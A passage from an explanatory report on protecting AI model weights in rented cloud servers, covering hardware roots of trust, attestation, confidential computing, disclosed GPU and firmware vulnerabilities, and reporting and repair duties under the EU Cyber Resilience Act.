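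A claim against the chip maker would be no easier. A tenant that installed the driver itself accepted the chip maker's licence, including its exclusions of liability. If the flaw was in the host software, the tenant has no contract with the chip maker and would have to sue in negligence. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence claims. Some cloud providers also have statutory security duties, but a regulator's fine for breaching them does not compensate the victim.

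Under the economic argument, the chip maker should bear much of this loss because it wrote the software and could have protected every tenant on every cloud with one repair. The cloud provider is the only party that deals with both the chip maker and the victim, so it could demand better terms from the chip maker and pass some of the benefit on to its tenants. But it has little financial reason to do so unless large customers insist, because its liability is capped at 12 months' fees.

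## Protection built into chips and servers, and proof that it is working

A tenant can expect little compensation if its model is stolen, so it has good reason to look for hardware that makes theft harder. Suppose the health insurer has trained a model on its own claims records and wants to run it on a rented GPU server. It wants evidence that the server runs genuine firmware and that the cloud provider's staff cannot read the model in memory. Chip makers sell features meant to provide both, but these work only if the chip designer, the server maker, the cloud provider and the insurer each do their part.

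### How a server starts

Firmware cannot be relied on to verify itself, because malicious firmware could report whatever its author wanted. The checks have to start from a part of the chip that an attacker cannot rewrite, called the root of trust. It is usually a small processor inside the larger chip, with its own secret and a short program stored permanently in read-only memory at the factory.

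Caliptra is an open design for such a part. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to Bryankel's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), a post on a Microsoft blog. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers processors, GPUs, network cards and drives for data centres. In its fullest form, a chip with Caliptra starts like this:

1. After power-on, Caliptra is one of the first parts of the chip to run. Its read-only program loads Caliptra's own firmware, checks the signature, records a hash of the firmware and starts it.
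2. Caliptra does the same for the firmware that controls the rest of the chip.
3. That firmware fetches the other programs the chip needs, and Caliptra approves each one before it runs.
4. When someone asks what the chip is running, Caliptra signs the recorded hashes and returns them.

The signature check is a form of secure boot, like the one in UEFI, and recording the hashes is called measured boot. Secure boot does not stop approved software with a flaw, such as the 18-year-old UEFI code, because its signature is genuine, but the recorded hash lets someone find out later that the flawed version is running.

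Caliptra must measure a program before it runs, because otherwise the program could falsify its own record. Caliptra's read-only program can hold only eight measurements before the main firmware starts. If a chip maker loads more than eight, it must switch off attestation until the next full restart, which leaves customers without proof that the protection is working.

Caliptra also ties the chip's signing keys to its firmware. It begins with a secret, s<sub>0</sub>, derived from a random number unique to the chip, and computes

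s<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, d)

s<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>)

Here h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are the hashes of the first and second firmware programs, and d records the chip's security state, including whether debugging is on. HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret. Each result produces a new signing key. Changing one bit of the first program changes h<sub>1</sub>, which changes s<sub>1</sub> and every key after it, so altered firmware cannot sign with the genuine firmware's key. The first program also does not pass s<sub>1</sub> to later programs, so they cannot impersonate it.

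| Party | What it must do | What fails if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Give each chip a unique secret, keep that secret from leaking at the factory, and sign firmware | Anyone with the secret can impersonate the chip |
| Server maker | Choose parts with a root of trust, lock their debug modes and pass on firmware fixes | An intruder can use an unchecked part to get beneath the checked ones |
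| Cloud provider | Approve firmware updates and register each chip on arrival | The server may run old firmware or contain a substituted part |
| Customer | Request the signed hashes and compare them with known good values | The protections may be off without the customer knowing |

Caliptra gives a cloud provider some protection against its own suppliers. As the chip's owner, the provider can store a hash of its public key in the chip, which will then run Caliptra firmware only if both the vendor and the provider have signed it. A thief with the vendor's signing key therefore could not install firmware on the provider's machines. The provider can also add its own random number when the chip arrives, which gives the chip a new identity that a thief could not work out from a secret stolen at the factory.

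The Caliptra specification leaves factory security to the vendor, although a leak there would undermine everything that depends on the chip's secret. It also leaves certification and some physical protections to whoever builds the chip. A buyer who sees Caliptra on a data sheet still has to ask about all three.

Chip makers can use the design free of charge, and no law specifically requires it. But SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported, after conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google intended to require it in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy, which would make it a contractual obligation for their suppliers. The cost should not be a serious obstacle. Bryankel puts the whole subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, not counting memory. At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a common AI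 chip. Nobody can add a root of trust to a chip after it is made, so the chip designer is the cheapest cost avoider.

### How the parts identify themselves

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) gives the chips in a GPU server a common way to check one another. DMTF, an industry standards group, published version 1.4.0 of its *SPDM Specification* in May 2025. In February 2026, ISO and IEC adopted a set of the SPDM documents as an international standard, titled *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

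When a processor checks a GPU, the two first agree on which cryptographic methods to use. The GPU sends a chain of certificates that links its key to its manufacturer's. The processor sends a random number, and the GPU signs it to prove that it holds the matching private key and is not replaying an old answer. The processor can then request the GPU's measurements and set up an encrypted connection.

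SPDM specifies the format of these messages and how to verify them. DMTF lets vendors decide how to make and install the keys, and it "strongly" recommends, but does not require, that every device have its own. If a vendor put the same key in every card, the exchange would still succeed, but an attacker who extracted the key from one card could impersonate all of them. Complying with SPDM is therefore weak evidence that a vendor handles its keys well.

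Another gap is that cloud providers and tenants have had to use a different method for each vendor to add their own identity certificates to a device. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a session for October 2026 in which engineers from Google and AMD would present a common method, expected to enter SPDM in version 1.5. A common method matters a good deal for defending against physical attacks, as well as for administrative convenience.

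### Checking a machine before sending it weights

The insurer is not in the data centre, so it needs the server to prove its condition over the network, a process called attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has published a general architecture for it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes the server that produces the evidence from the "verifier" that evaluates it and the "relying party" that acts on the result. Someone, usually the manufacturer, must also vouch for the chip's key and publish the hashes of good firmware. The document is informational, so it supplies a shared vocabulary but imposes no requirements on vendors.

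One of its examples resembles the insurer's problem. A company wants to protect a machine-learning model on a customer's device, so it releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device passes attestation. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a detailed scheme of this kind in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works.

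The insurer would send the weights encrypted and leave the decryption key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only under fixed conditions. The program that will run the model requests a single-use challenge from the broker. The processor, and the GPU if the insurer requires it, then produce signed evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a key for receiving secrets. The challenge prevents an intruder from reusing old evidence, and the key for receiving secrets prevents an intruder from redirecting the weights to another program. The broker checks the signatures and confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates. If anything does not match, it withholds the decryption key. Otherwise, it encrypts that key so that only the measured program can open it.

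OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. The public test suite, however, uses invented evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing all 91 tests verifies the program's logic but not the hardware.

Even when the hardware is genuine, the insurer has to decide what evidence to accept. It can interpret a measurement only by comparing it with a list of known good values. The chip designer and server maker must publish those values and withdraw the ones for firmware with known flaws. The cloud provider must pass the evidence on to the insurer. If the insurer instead accepts the verdict of a verifier that the cloud provider runs, it is still trusting the company whose honesty it wants to check.

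Attestation also shares a limit with the file check that Eclypsium bypassed. The usual measurements describe software as it was when it loaded, so a report based on them could remain valid after someone changed the weights in memory.

### Apple's public log

Few customers can judge whether a hash belongs to trustworthy software. Apple has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders make that judgment for them. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute, which uses servers with Apple's own chips to answer AI requests too demanding for an iPhone.

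Apple promised to record every production version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but cannot secretly edit. The user's phone encrypts a request so that only servers running a version in the log can read it. Apple publishes these versions for inspection, provides tools for running them on a Mac, and releases the source code of some important components. It has offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. The design also omits remote login and general debugging tools, which administrators could use to look at requests.

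If Apple made a special version of the software to spy on one person, the phone would not send the request unless Apple had entered that version in the log, where researchers could find it. Apple made these commitments voluntarily, but they are specific enough for an outsider to show that Apple had broken one.

Apple still designs the chip, runs the servers and writes the phone software that does the checking. A backdoor in the chip would not appear in the log. But the insurer would still learn more from this arrangement than from an ordinary rented server, where it usually cannot inspect the provider's host software.

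### Extending protection to the GPU

Attestation establishes what a machine started with, and confidential computing is meant to keep others out of its memory after that. AMD's version for whole virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it restricts what the hypervisor can do to that memory. The provider's staff can start, stop or move the resulting confidential virtual machine, but they cannot read the data in its memory.

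This does little to help the insurer if the weights then travel unprotected to a GPU. On the H100, Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing, the driver inside the virtual machine uses SPDM to authenticate the GPU and agree on keys. The driver and GPU then encrypt everything they exchange and pass it through ordinary memory that both can reach. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU also blocks outside access to its memory. The extra copying and encryption slow down work that moves a lot of data.

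A newer standard, TDISP, removes this detour by giving the GPU access to the virtual machine's protected memory. It comes from PCI-SIG, the industry group responsible for PCI Express, the connection between processors and GPUs. Nvidia advertised Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100's, as the first capable of this kind of protection.

Trusted firmware on the processor first authenticates the GPU and sets up encryption on the connection. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the virtual machine, and the GPU locks the settings that affect security. The virtual machine then checks the GPU's certificates, its measurements and a report of the locked settings. The processor lets the GPU access protected memory only if the virtual machine accepts them. If someone later changes a locked setting, the GPU must enter an error state and stop exposing the virtual machine's data. The GPU has to lock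 its settings before the virtual machine checks them, because a malicious hypervisor could otherwise present safe settings and change them after the check.

Both chip designers must implement TDISP, the server maker must supply a board and firmware that support the encrypted connection, and the cloud provider must turn that connection on. Under TDISP, the tenant's virtual machine determines whether a GPU is acceptable, so a tenant whose software accepts any GPU could send its weights to one with outdated firmware.

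Properly configured confidential computing should stop a network card or management controller from reading the virtual machine's memory or making a precise change to it, the kind of access Eclypsium demonstrated. It doesn't protect against flaws in the model-serving software inside the virtual machine, and it can't stop the provider from switching the machine off.

### The flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit

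Many AI services rely on ordinary containers or virtual machines to separate their customers. In July 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, free software that gives containers access to a GPU. The flaw could let a malicious container take control of the host machine. The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), rates it 9.0 out of 10, or critical, partly because an attacker needed few privileges and no action by a victim.

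Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the flaw, which Wiz said affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). Not all of these environments exposed models to theft by strangers, since a company that runs only its own containers on its own server doesn't share it with other customers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the danger as greatest in managed AI services that let several customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, where one customer could have read or altered the models of all the others on the machine.

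Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025, at a hacking contest in Berlin, and Nvidia published a fix 59 days later. Only Nvidia could issue the official fix, but it could not install the fix on other companies' machines. In its bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), Nvidia told users to install the new version, gave a temporary workaround and disclaimed all warranties.

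Cloud providers often left customers to install the fixes. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) supplied a corrected package for Amazon's version of Linux on 17 July and gave users the command to install it. Huawei Cloud released a corrected add-on for its container service, but customers had to do the upgrade. Huawei Cloud's security notice (2025) advised them not to run containers from untrusted sources until they had upgraded.

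EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, set a deadline and a penalty, neither of which appears in Nvidia's bulletin or the two cloud providers' notices. EGI's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), dated 17 July, required every site to patch the software, apply the workaround or remove the toolkit by the start of 24 July. Sites had this obligation as members of the federation, and those that failed to act risked suspension.

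The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 18 July 2025, but this was only a day after Wiz published the details, so the entry is weak evidence about what happened later.

A provider could have protected its customers from one another before the patch existed. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. Upwind, another security company, points out that an attacker who escapes from a container running in a virtual machine is still inside the virtual machine. Other customers are therefore safe if each customer has its own virtual machine, which only the provider can arrange.

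Providers can hardly call such a flaw unforeseeable, because Wiz had disclosed a similar one in the same toolkit in 2024. That year, AWS's *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024) also listed services whose customers had to act. Nvidia disclosed another flaw in July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, rates it 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no suitable workaround. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, called the 2025 flaw an industry-wide risk because Nvidia's code sits beneath nearly every AI workload. A court applying Learned Hand's formula would probably expect a provider of shared GPUs to plan for the next such flaw, and virtual machines are a well-established precaution.

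### Physical attacks on protected memory

Confidential computing has a weakness that patching a container toolkit would not fix. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, named after trusted execution environments, the general term for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines. The attacker needs physical access to the server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how a device attached to the memory connection reads encrypted data, and the attacker builds a dictionary that translates some of it back. The dictionary works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000.

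According to The Hacker News (2025), they used this access to extract private signing keys, even though an AMD feature for hiding encrypted memory was switched on. The attack also affects GPUs, because researchers quoted by SecurityWeek say Nvidia's confidential computing uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. The insurer relies on that virtual machine to confirm that it is using a genuine, protected GPU. Someone who has stolen the processor's attestation keys can falsely confirm this.

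Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel repeated a statement to the same effect that it had made about similar attacks on older memory.

There is an engineering case for this exclusion. To make repeated data look different each time, the processor could store a counter with every block of memory and change it at every write. In a simple design, an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block would take up 128 gigabytes of every terabyte. More compact designs exist, but reading and checking the counters still takes time. Every buyer would pay for this protection, including the many whose servers will never be physically attacked. Locks and guards may well be cheaper. AMD can also point out that its technical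 paper had already listed physical attacks as excluded, so buyers had notice.

In reply, *TEE.fail* describes cloud users who upload data to servers they do not control and rely on protected environments to keep it private. On that view, a defence that fails against someone standing next to the server fails against one of the people the customer was worried about. The attack's low cost also weakens the argument that only a rich and determined attacker could carry it out. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, though these are likely to be expensive. At the time of disclosure, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice.

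The researchers have the stronger argument where a vendor or cloud provider advertises protection from the operator without mentioning the exception. An insurer that has never heard of SEV-SNP is unlikely to learn of the exception from a line in a technical paper. Even a customer that read the line would have few alternatives, because both leading makers of server processors exclude these attacks.

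Part of the security duty passes from the chip maker to the cloud provider that runs the data centre. A chip maker cannot stop a technician from opening a server in someone else's data centre, but the provider chooses the staff, controls access to the building and can inspect the machines. AWS already accepts responsibility for its buildings and hardware. If an outsider or a rogue employee attaches a device to a server, the provider has failed to secure its data centre.

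Guards do not protect against a dishonest provider, however, or one that a government orders to cooperate. They also cannot stop an attacker from buying a server, extracting its keys at home and using them to pose as a machine in a well-guarded data centre. Pogorelec notes that nobody can tell from a valid signature whether the key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker.

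Birkholz and colleagues describe a partial answer. Because physical possession makes attacks easier, a verifier can choose to trust only particular machines, such as those on the owner's premises, instead of every machine from a given manufacturer. The cloud provider would have to register the chips it has installed and vouch for them, and the insurer would have to reject all others. The method that Google and AMD engineers proposed for SPDM would help by giving providers and tenants a standard way to add their own certificates. Chip designers would still have to revoke keys that they learn someone has stolen.

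The processor makers' position has not visibly changed for the products on sale in 2026. Intel's notice covers Xeon 6, a current line of server processors, and AMD's notice lists no revision since it was first published. In September 2026, OPAQUE pointed users of its new scheme to the research on physical attacks and did not claim to have solved the problem. Caliptra 2.1 goes somewhat further. Its threat model includes attackers who probe the outside of a chip, though not those who open the package, and it strongly recommends countermeasures. However, these countermeasures protect the secrets inside the root of trust, whereas TEE.fail reads memory outside the processor.

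Apple both designs the chips and operates the servers, so it remains responsible for any threat that the chips' protections exclude. Apple says it photographs the components of each Private Cloud Compute server in detail, seals the machine with a tamper switch and checks it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. An insurer that rents from a cloud provider can ask for similar checks in its contract. If the insurer does not trust the provider, it should keep its model weights in a building it controls.

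## Finding, reporting and repairing flaws after sale

A server can pass every check on arrival and still contain a flaw that nobody discovers for years. Someone then has to write a fix, deliver it and warn the people who depend on the machine. Nvidia did this for its Container Toolkit while disclaiming all warranties. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is making such work a legal duty. It covers hardware and software that can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, which includes almost every part of an AI server.

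Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, including flaws in products they sold years ago. Its duties to design products securely and repair their flaws start on 11 December 2027. They will apply to products that reach the EU market from that date, and to older products only if someone substantially modifies them. An ordinary security update does not normally count as a substantial modification.

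For hardware, the relevant date is when the individual unit reaches the market. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) makes this point, citing the EU's general guide to product rules. Two identical servers could therefore come with different legal duties if one reached the market in November 2027 and the other in January 2028.

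The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators will probably follow it.

### Manufacturers and their suppliers

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which is the company that makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name, even if the product is free. Nvidia is therefore the manufacturer of its GPUs, although TSMC fabricates the chips. Dell is the manufacturer of a Dell server, including the parts it bought from others. A firm that writes firmware is also a manufacturer if it puts that firmware on the EU market separately. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer must check that the manufacturer has done the required assessment and paperwork.

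A GPU's driver probably counts as part of the GPU. In its draft guidance, the European Commission treats a printer and the drivers it needs as a single product, even when customers download the drivers separately. By the same reasoning, Nvidia would have to treat a flaw in its driver as a flaw in the GPU, regardless of the warranty terms in the driver's licence.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from. But free software can fall under the Act if its publisher uses it to make money from other products, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the final guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Nvidia's Container Toolkit is free and open source, but the Act probably covers it because it seems to support Nvidia's GPU sales.

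Article 13 requires manufacturers to take care that bought-in components do not undermine the security of the whole product. Depending on the risk, a server maker might check that a component has the CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules), look at its history of security updates, search public databases for known flaws or run its own tests. If the server maker finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the component's maker, share any fix it has written and deal with the flaw in its own product.

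According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance says a manufacturer need not report a flaw to a component's maker if it can confirm that the maker already knows, or if nobody maintains the component any longer. A server maker still has to deal with flaws in unmaintained components, which is a good reason not to build abandoned software into a server.

These rules fill a gap in CoSAI's framework, which gave firmware writers no role. They also prevent a server maker from avoiding responsibility to a regulator by blaming its supplier for a flaw. But the server maker may lack the source code or signing key needed to fix the flaw, so it still needs a contract that obliges the supplier to help. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to review their supplier contracts for this reason.

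The Act mostly follows the economic argument for putting duties on the party that can make one repair for everyone. It is stricter on small suppliers than that argument supports, since a workaround may be cheaper than a repair when a supplier has few customers. Small companies have the same basic duty to repair flaws as large ones, although regulators must consider a company's size when they set a fine. What a company must do depends on the risk that the flaw poses.

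### How long fixes must continue

A manufacturer must handle flaws throughout the support period, which must reflect how long customers can be expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The law firm Lewis Silkin calls this "a floor (and not a default)". If customers can reasonably expect to run a server for eight years, one sold in January 2028 needs support until January 2036. At the time of purchase, the manufacturer must state the month and year in which support ends.

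During this period, the manufacturer must fix flaws "without delay" and publish information about the flaws it has fixed. Updates must be free, although a manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. That exception may matter for large cloud providers, which often order servers built to their own designs. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the end of the support period if that is later.

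Manufacturers can stop fixing an old version of their software if customers can move to the latest one for free and without buying new hardware. If a GPU maker's latest driver no longer works on a card still within its support period, the maker would have to keep fixing the last driver that does, because customers would need a new card to use the latest one.

Manufacturers choose the support period themselves, and they may take into account what their competitors offer and how long the makers of core components provide support. If every maker of AI servers offered five years, each could cite the others to justify its own period. The Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if regulators' data suggest that support periods are inadequate. Even a long period would not cover every old flaw. A motherboard sold 18 years ago with the UEFI flaw that Google's and Anthropic's models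 found would almost certainly be out of support.

### The reporting clock

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The theft of a firmware signing key would probably be a severe incident, because the thief could use the key to put malicious code onto customers' machines.

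| Deadline | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Early warning | Early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act |
| 72 hours after it becomes aware | Nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do | Initial assessment, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour report |

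The reports go through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it fails to inform them in time, the national team can do so itself.

The time limit for reporting an exploited flaw starts when the manufacturer becomes "aware" of the exploitation, not at the first rumour of an attack. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a blog post by a German security consultancy, explains that the manufacturer first makes a prompt initial assessment. It becomes aware when that assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its own product. A server maker therefore doesn't have to report every attack on a component it uses. It has to check whether its servers contain the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that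 code, and whether anyone has exploited it there.

Manufacturers have some room to delay reporting. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. An investigator would have to reconstruct that time from the manufacturer's own records.

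The larger problem for AI infrastructure is that nobody may notice an attack. A published demonstration does not trigger the reporting deadline, so neither Eclypsium's work on altered weights nor Wiz's on the Container Toolkit would have required a report. If a real attacker used Eclypsium's method, users would see no sign of it. The manufacturer does not normally monitor its customers' servers, and the Act allows customers to report attacks but does not require them to.

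One argument against reporting so early is that the manufacturer may have no fix within 24 hours, and a database of flaws that attackers can still use would be worth stealing. The Act partly addresses this risk. The early warning can be brief, and the national team can delay passing details to other countries when there are good security reasons. If no fix exists, ENISA must restrict the information to those who need it. These precautions still depend on the security of a platform that opened only in September 2026.

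The reporting duty continues after support ends, so a manufacturer could have to report an attack on an old server whose flaws it no longer has to repair. It does not have to report exploitation that it knew about before 11 September 2026.

A manufacturer that breaches its main duties, including the reporting duty, can face the Act's highest fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, the 2.5% limit would be €2.5 billion. Micro and small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. It is less clear when the fines start. The Act brings forward the article on reporting but not the article on penalties, which, read literally, applies only from 11 December 2027, so a manufacturer that fails to report on time before then may face little risk of a fine under the Act.

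### Which products need an outside check

From December 2027, every product the Act covers must meet its basic security requirements. The product's category determines who must check this before it goes on sale.

| Category | Examples in AI infrastructure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most complete servers, probably ordinary GPUs | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, UEFI firmware, network cards, switches, processors with security functions | The manufacturer if it fully applies a suitable recognised standard, otherwise an outside assessor |
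| Important, class II | Hypervisors, container runtimes, tamper-resistant processors | An outside assessor |
| Critical | Trusted platform modules (small security chips that store keys) and hardware security modules (sealed devices that do the same for data centres) | An outside assessor |

The manufacturer of an important product can check it without an outside assessor if the product is open source. This may exempt some widely used hypervisors and container tools from outside assessment, even though they keep tenants separate from each other.

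For class I products, the most useful recognised standards are harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal as a way to comply. By 27 July 2026 the EU had cited none for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Two CENELEC drafts are relevant to chip makers: *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) and, for chips that face a more capable attacker, *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026). If the EU cites the first draft in time, many processor makers will be able to assess their own products, so they have a strong interest in its contents.

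The descriptions of these categories in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) mention neither GPUs nor AI chips. A product belongs to a category only if the category describes the product's core functionality, meaning the main features it needs to do its job. A smartphone, for example, is not classed as an operating system even though it contains one. An ordinary GPU's core function is calculation, so it probably stays in the default category even if it contains a root of trust.

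A data-centre GPU with confidential computing is harder to classify. Class I includes processors that perform "central processing functions" and also offer features, such as trusted execution environments, that protect other products or services. AMD's and Intel's server processors seem to fit this description. Nvidia's H100 offers similar protection, but it is debatable whether a GPU does central processing. A custom AI chip could fall into another class I category, for application-specific chips with security functions.

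A chip maker that wanted to avoid an outside check might describe confidential computing as an extra. The draft guidance warns manufacturers against playing down a function to escape stricter assessment, and a regulator could compare the technical file with the advertising. Nvidia has promoted confidential computing as a selling point of its data-centre GPUs, so it could have difficulty arguing that the function is an extra.

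Management controllers have no category of their own, despite their power over the server. Their firmware might count as an operating system or a network management system, both of which are in class I. If it counts as neither, the manufacturer can assess it without outside help.

### Why remote services usually fall outside

The Act regulates products that a company supplies to users. According to the final guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses is "not, on that basis alone, a product with digital elements". The Act therefore usually doesn't cover rented GPU servers or chatbots that people use only through a web browser. A separate EU law on network security covers cloud services.

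This division makes some sense, because a provider that finds a flaw in its own service can repair it for every customer at once, so rules about support periods and delivering updates matter less. But the division also affects hardware. Dell has a manufacturer's duties when it sells a server to a cloud provider. If the provider instead designs its own chips, servers and hypervisor and only rents out access to them, it does not appear to put any of them on the market, so the Act would not require it to have them assessed.

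The Act covers a remote service as part of a product if the service processes data at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the product's manufacturer developed the service's software or had it developed. Apple's Private Cloud Compute probably meets this test, because iPhones rely on Apple's server software for some AI functions.

The health insurer could be caught in the same way. If customers download its app and the insurer markets it under its own name, the insurer is a manufacturer. The software that it has developed to answer questions on rented servers would be part of the product. Schutzwerk notes that it makes no difference if a manufacturer's software runs on another company's infrastructure. The rented servers themselves would not be part of the app, but the insurer would have to consider the risks of relying on them. (An app that gives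 advice about chest pain may legally be a medical device. In that case the Act would not apply, because medical devices have their own EU rules.)

### How the AMI repair reached the machines

A flaw in management controllers shows how long a repair can take to pass through the supply chain. AMI, an American company, writes MegaRAC, controller firmware that more than a dozen manufacturers build into their products. In 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The controller trusted network requests that appeared to come from inside the server. By forging part of a request, an attacker could take over the controller without a password, install malware or leave the server unable to start.

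The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight Nvidia GPUs that HPE sells for AI work.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI released its fix, and HPE and Lenovo released updates | 0 |
| 18 March | Eclypsium published the details and knew of no attacks | 7 |
| 23 April | News outlets reported that Asus had released fixes for four workstation motherboards | 43 |
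| 25 June | The US agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw | 106 |
| 16 July | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to act | 127 |

Each server maker had to adapt AMI's fix to its own products, test it and release it before operators could install it. Installing it meant taking servers out of service, which is expensive when a server holds eight AI chips. In March, Eclypsium had found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Operators should not have exposed these controllers, and suppliers could not correct that mistake for them.

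CISA did not identify the attackers or the owners of the servers they attacked. The date the attacks began is not public, so operators had at most 106 days between AMI's fix and the first confirmed attack. Some had much less because their server maker's update came later.

If the same events had happened in 2026, with CISA's announcement at noon on 5 December, AMI's fix would have come out on 21 August. The European reporting duty would not have applied during the 106 days between them unless AMI or a server maker had learned of an attack. After the announcement, AMI would have had to decide quickly whether the evidence was reliable. If it had decided at once that it was, its early warning would have been due by noon on 6 December and its fuller report by noon on 8 December.

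The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, which in this case would have been 4 September, three months before anyone confirmed an attack. A regulator would presumably not punish AMI for missing a deadline that had already passed by then. AMI's safest course would be to put everything into the 72-hour report, because the Act requires a final report only if the manufacturer has not already given the information.

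HPE, Lenovo and Asus might not have to report. They would learn from CISA's announcement that someone had attacked MegaRAC, but not whether the attack involved one of their servers. They would have to investigate to find out, and their customers might not know either.

The rules that start in December 2027 would do more to speed up the repair. AMI and the server makers would have to fix the flaw without delay in the products those rules cover. The Act sets no number of days for "without delay", so a regulator would have to judge whether Asus took too long. Asus could fairly reply that a bad firmware update can disable a server and that testing takes time. The regulator would want to know when Asus received AMI's code, since HPE and Lenovo had updates ready on the first day.

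A regulator might also question AMI's testing. Eclypsium found the flaw while studying AMI's repair of a similar one, which Eclypsium had disclosed in 2023. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers should regularly review whether newly discovered flaws require changes to their tests under the final guidance. Under that standard, AMI would have had to explain why its own tests had not found a second way past the same password check.

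### GPUHammer and the limits of advice

Some flaws cannot be fully repaired. University of Toronto researchers used a Rowhammer attack called GPUHammer to ruin a model's accuracy on an Nvidia RTX A6000. They produced eight bit flips in total. They told Nvidia in January 2025 and published in July, when Nvidia advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC).

ECC stores extra bits alongside the data, which let the memory system correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. It would have corrected every flip the researchers produced, because each affected a single bit. But the A6000 came with ECC switched off. The researchers found that switching it on slowed AI models by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. A company running 100 of these cards at full capacity might need about ten more to do the same work, and a model that barely fits in 48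 gigabytes would no longer fit.

The Act's repair duties do not apply to A6000 cards sold before December 2027. If Nvidia sold a card with the same weakness and default setting in 2028, would advice to turn on ECC be enough to meet those duties?

Nvidia would have a reasonable case. The weakness is physical and lies in memory chips that another company makes, so no software update can remove it. The attacker has to run a program on the same card. An architect who draws buildings on an unshared card faces little danger, so ECC would slow the work for little benefit. Customers know whether they share their cards, so under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test they may be better placed to decide whether ECC is worth using. The Act also requires manufacturers to fix flaws "in relation to the risks", and the reporting rules recognise measures that reduce a risk without removing it.

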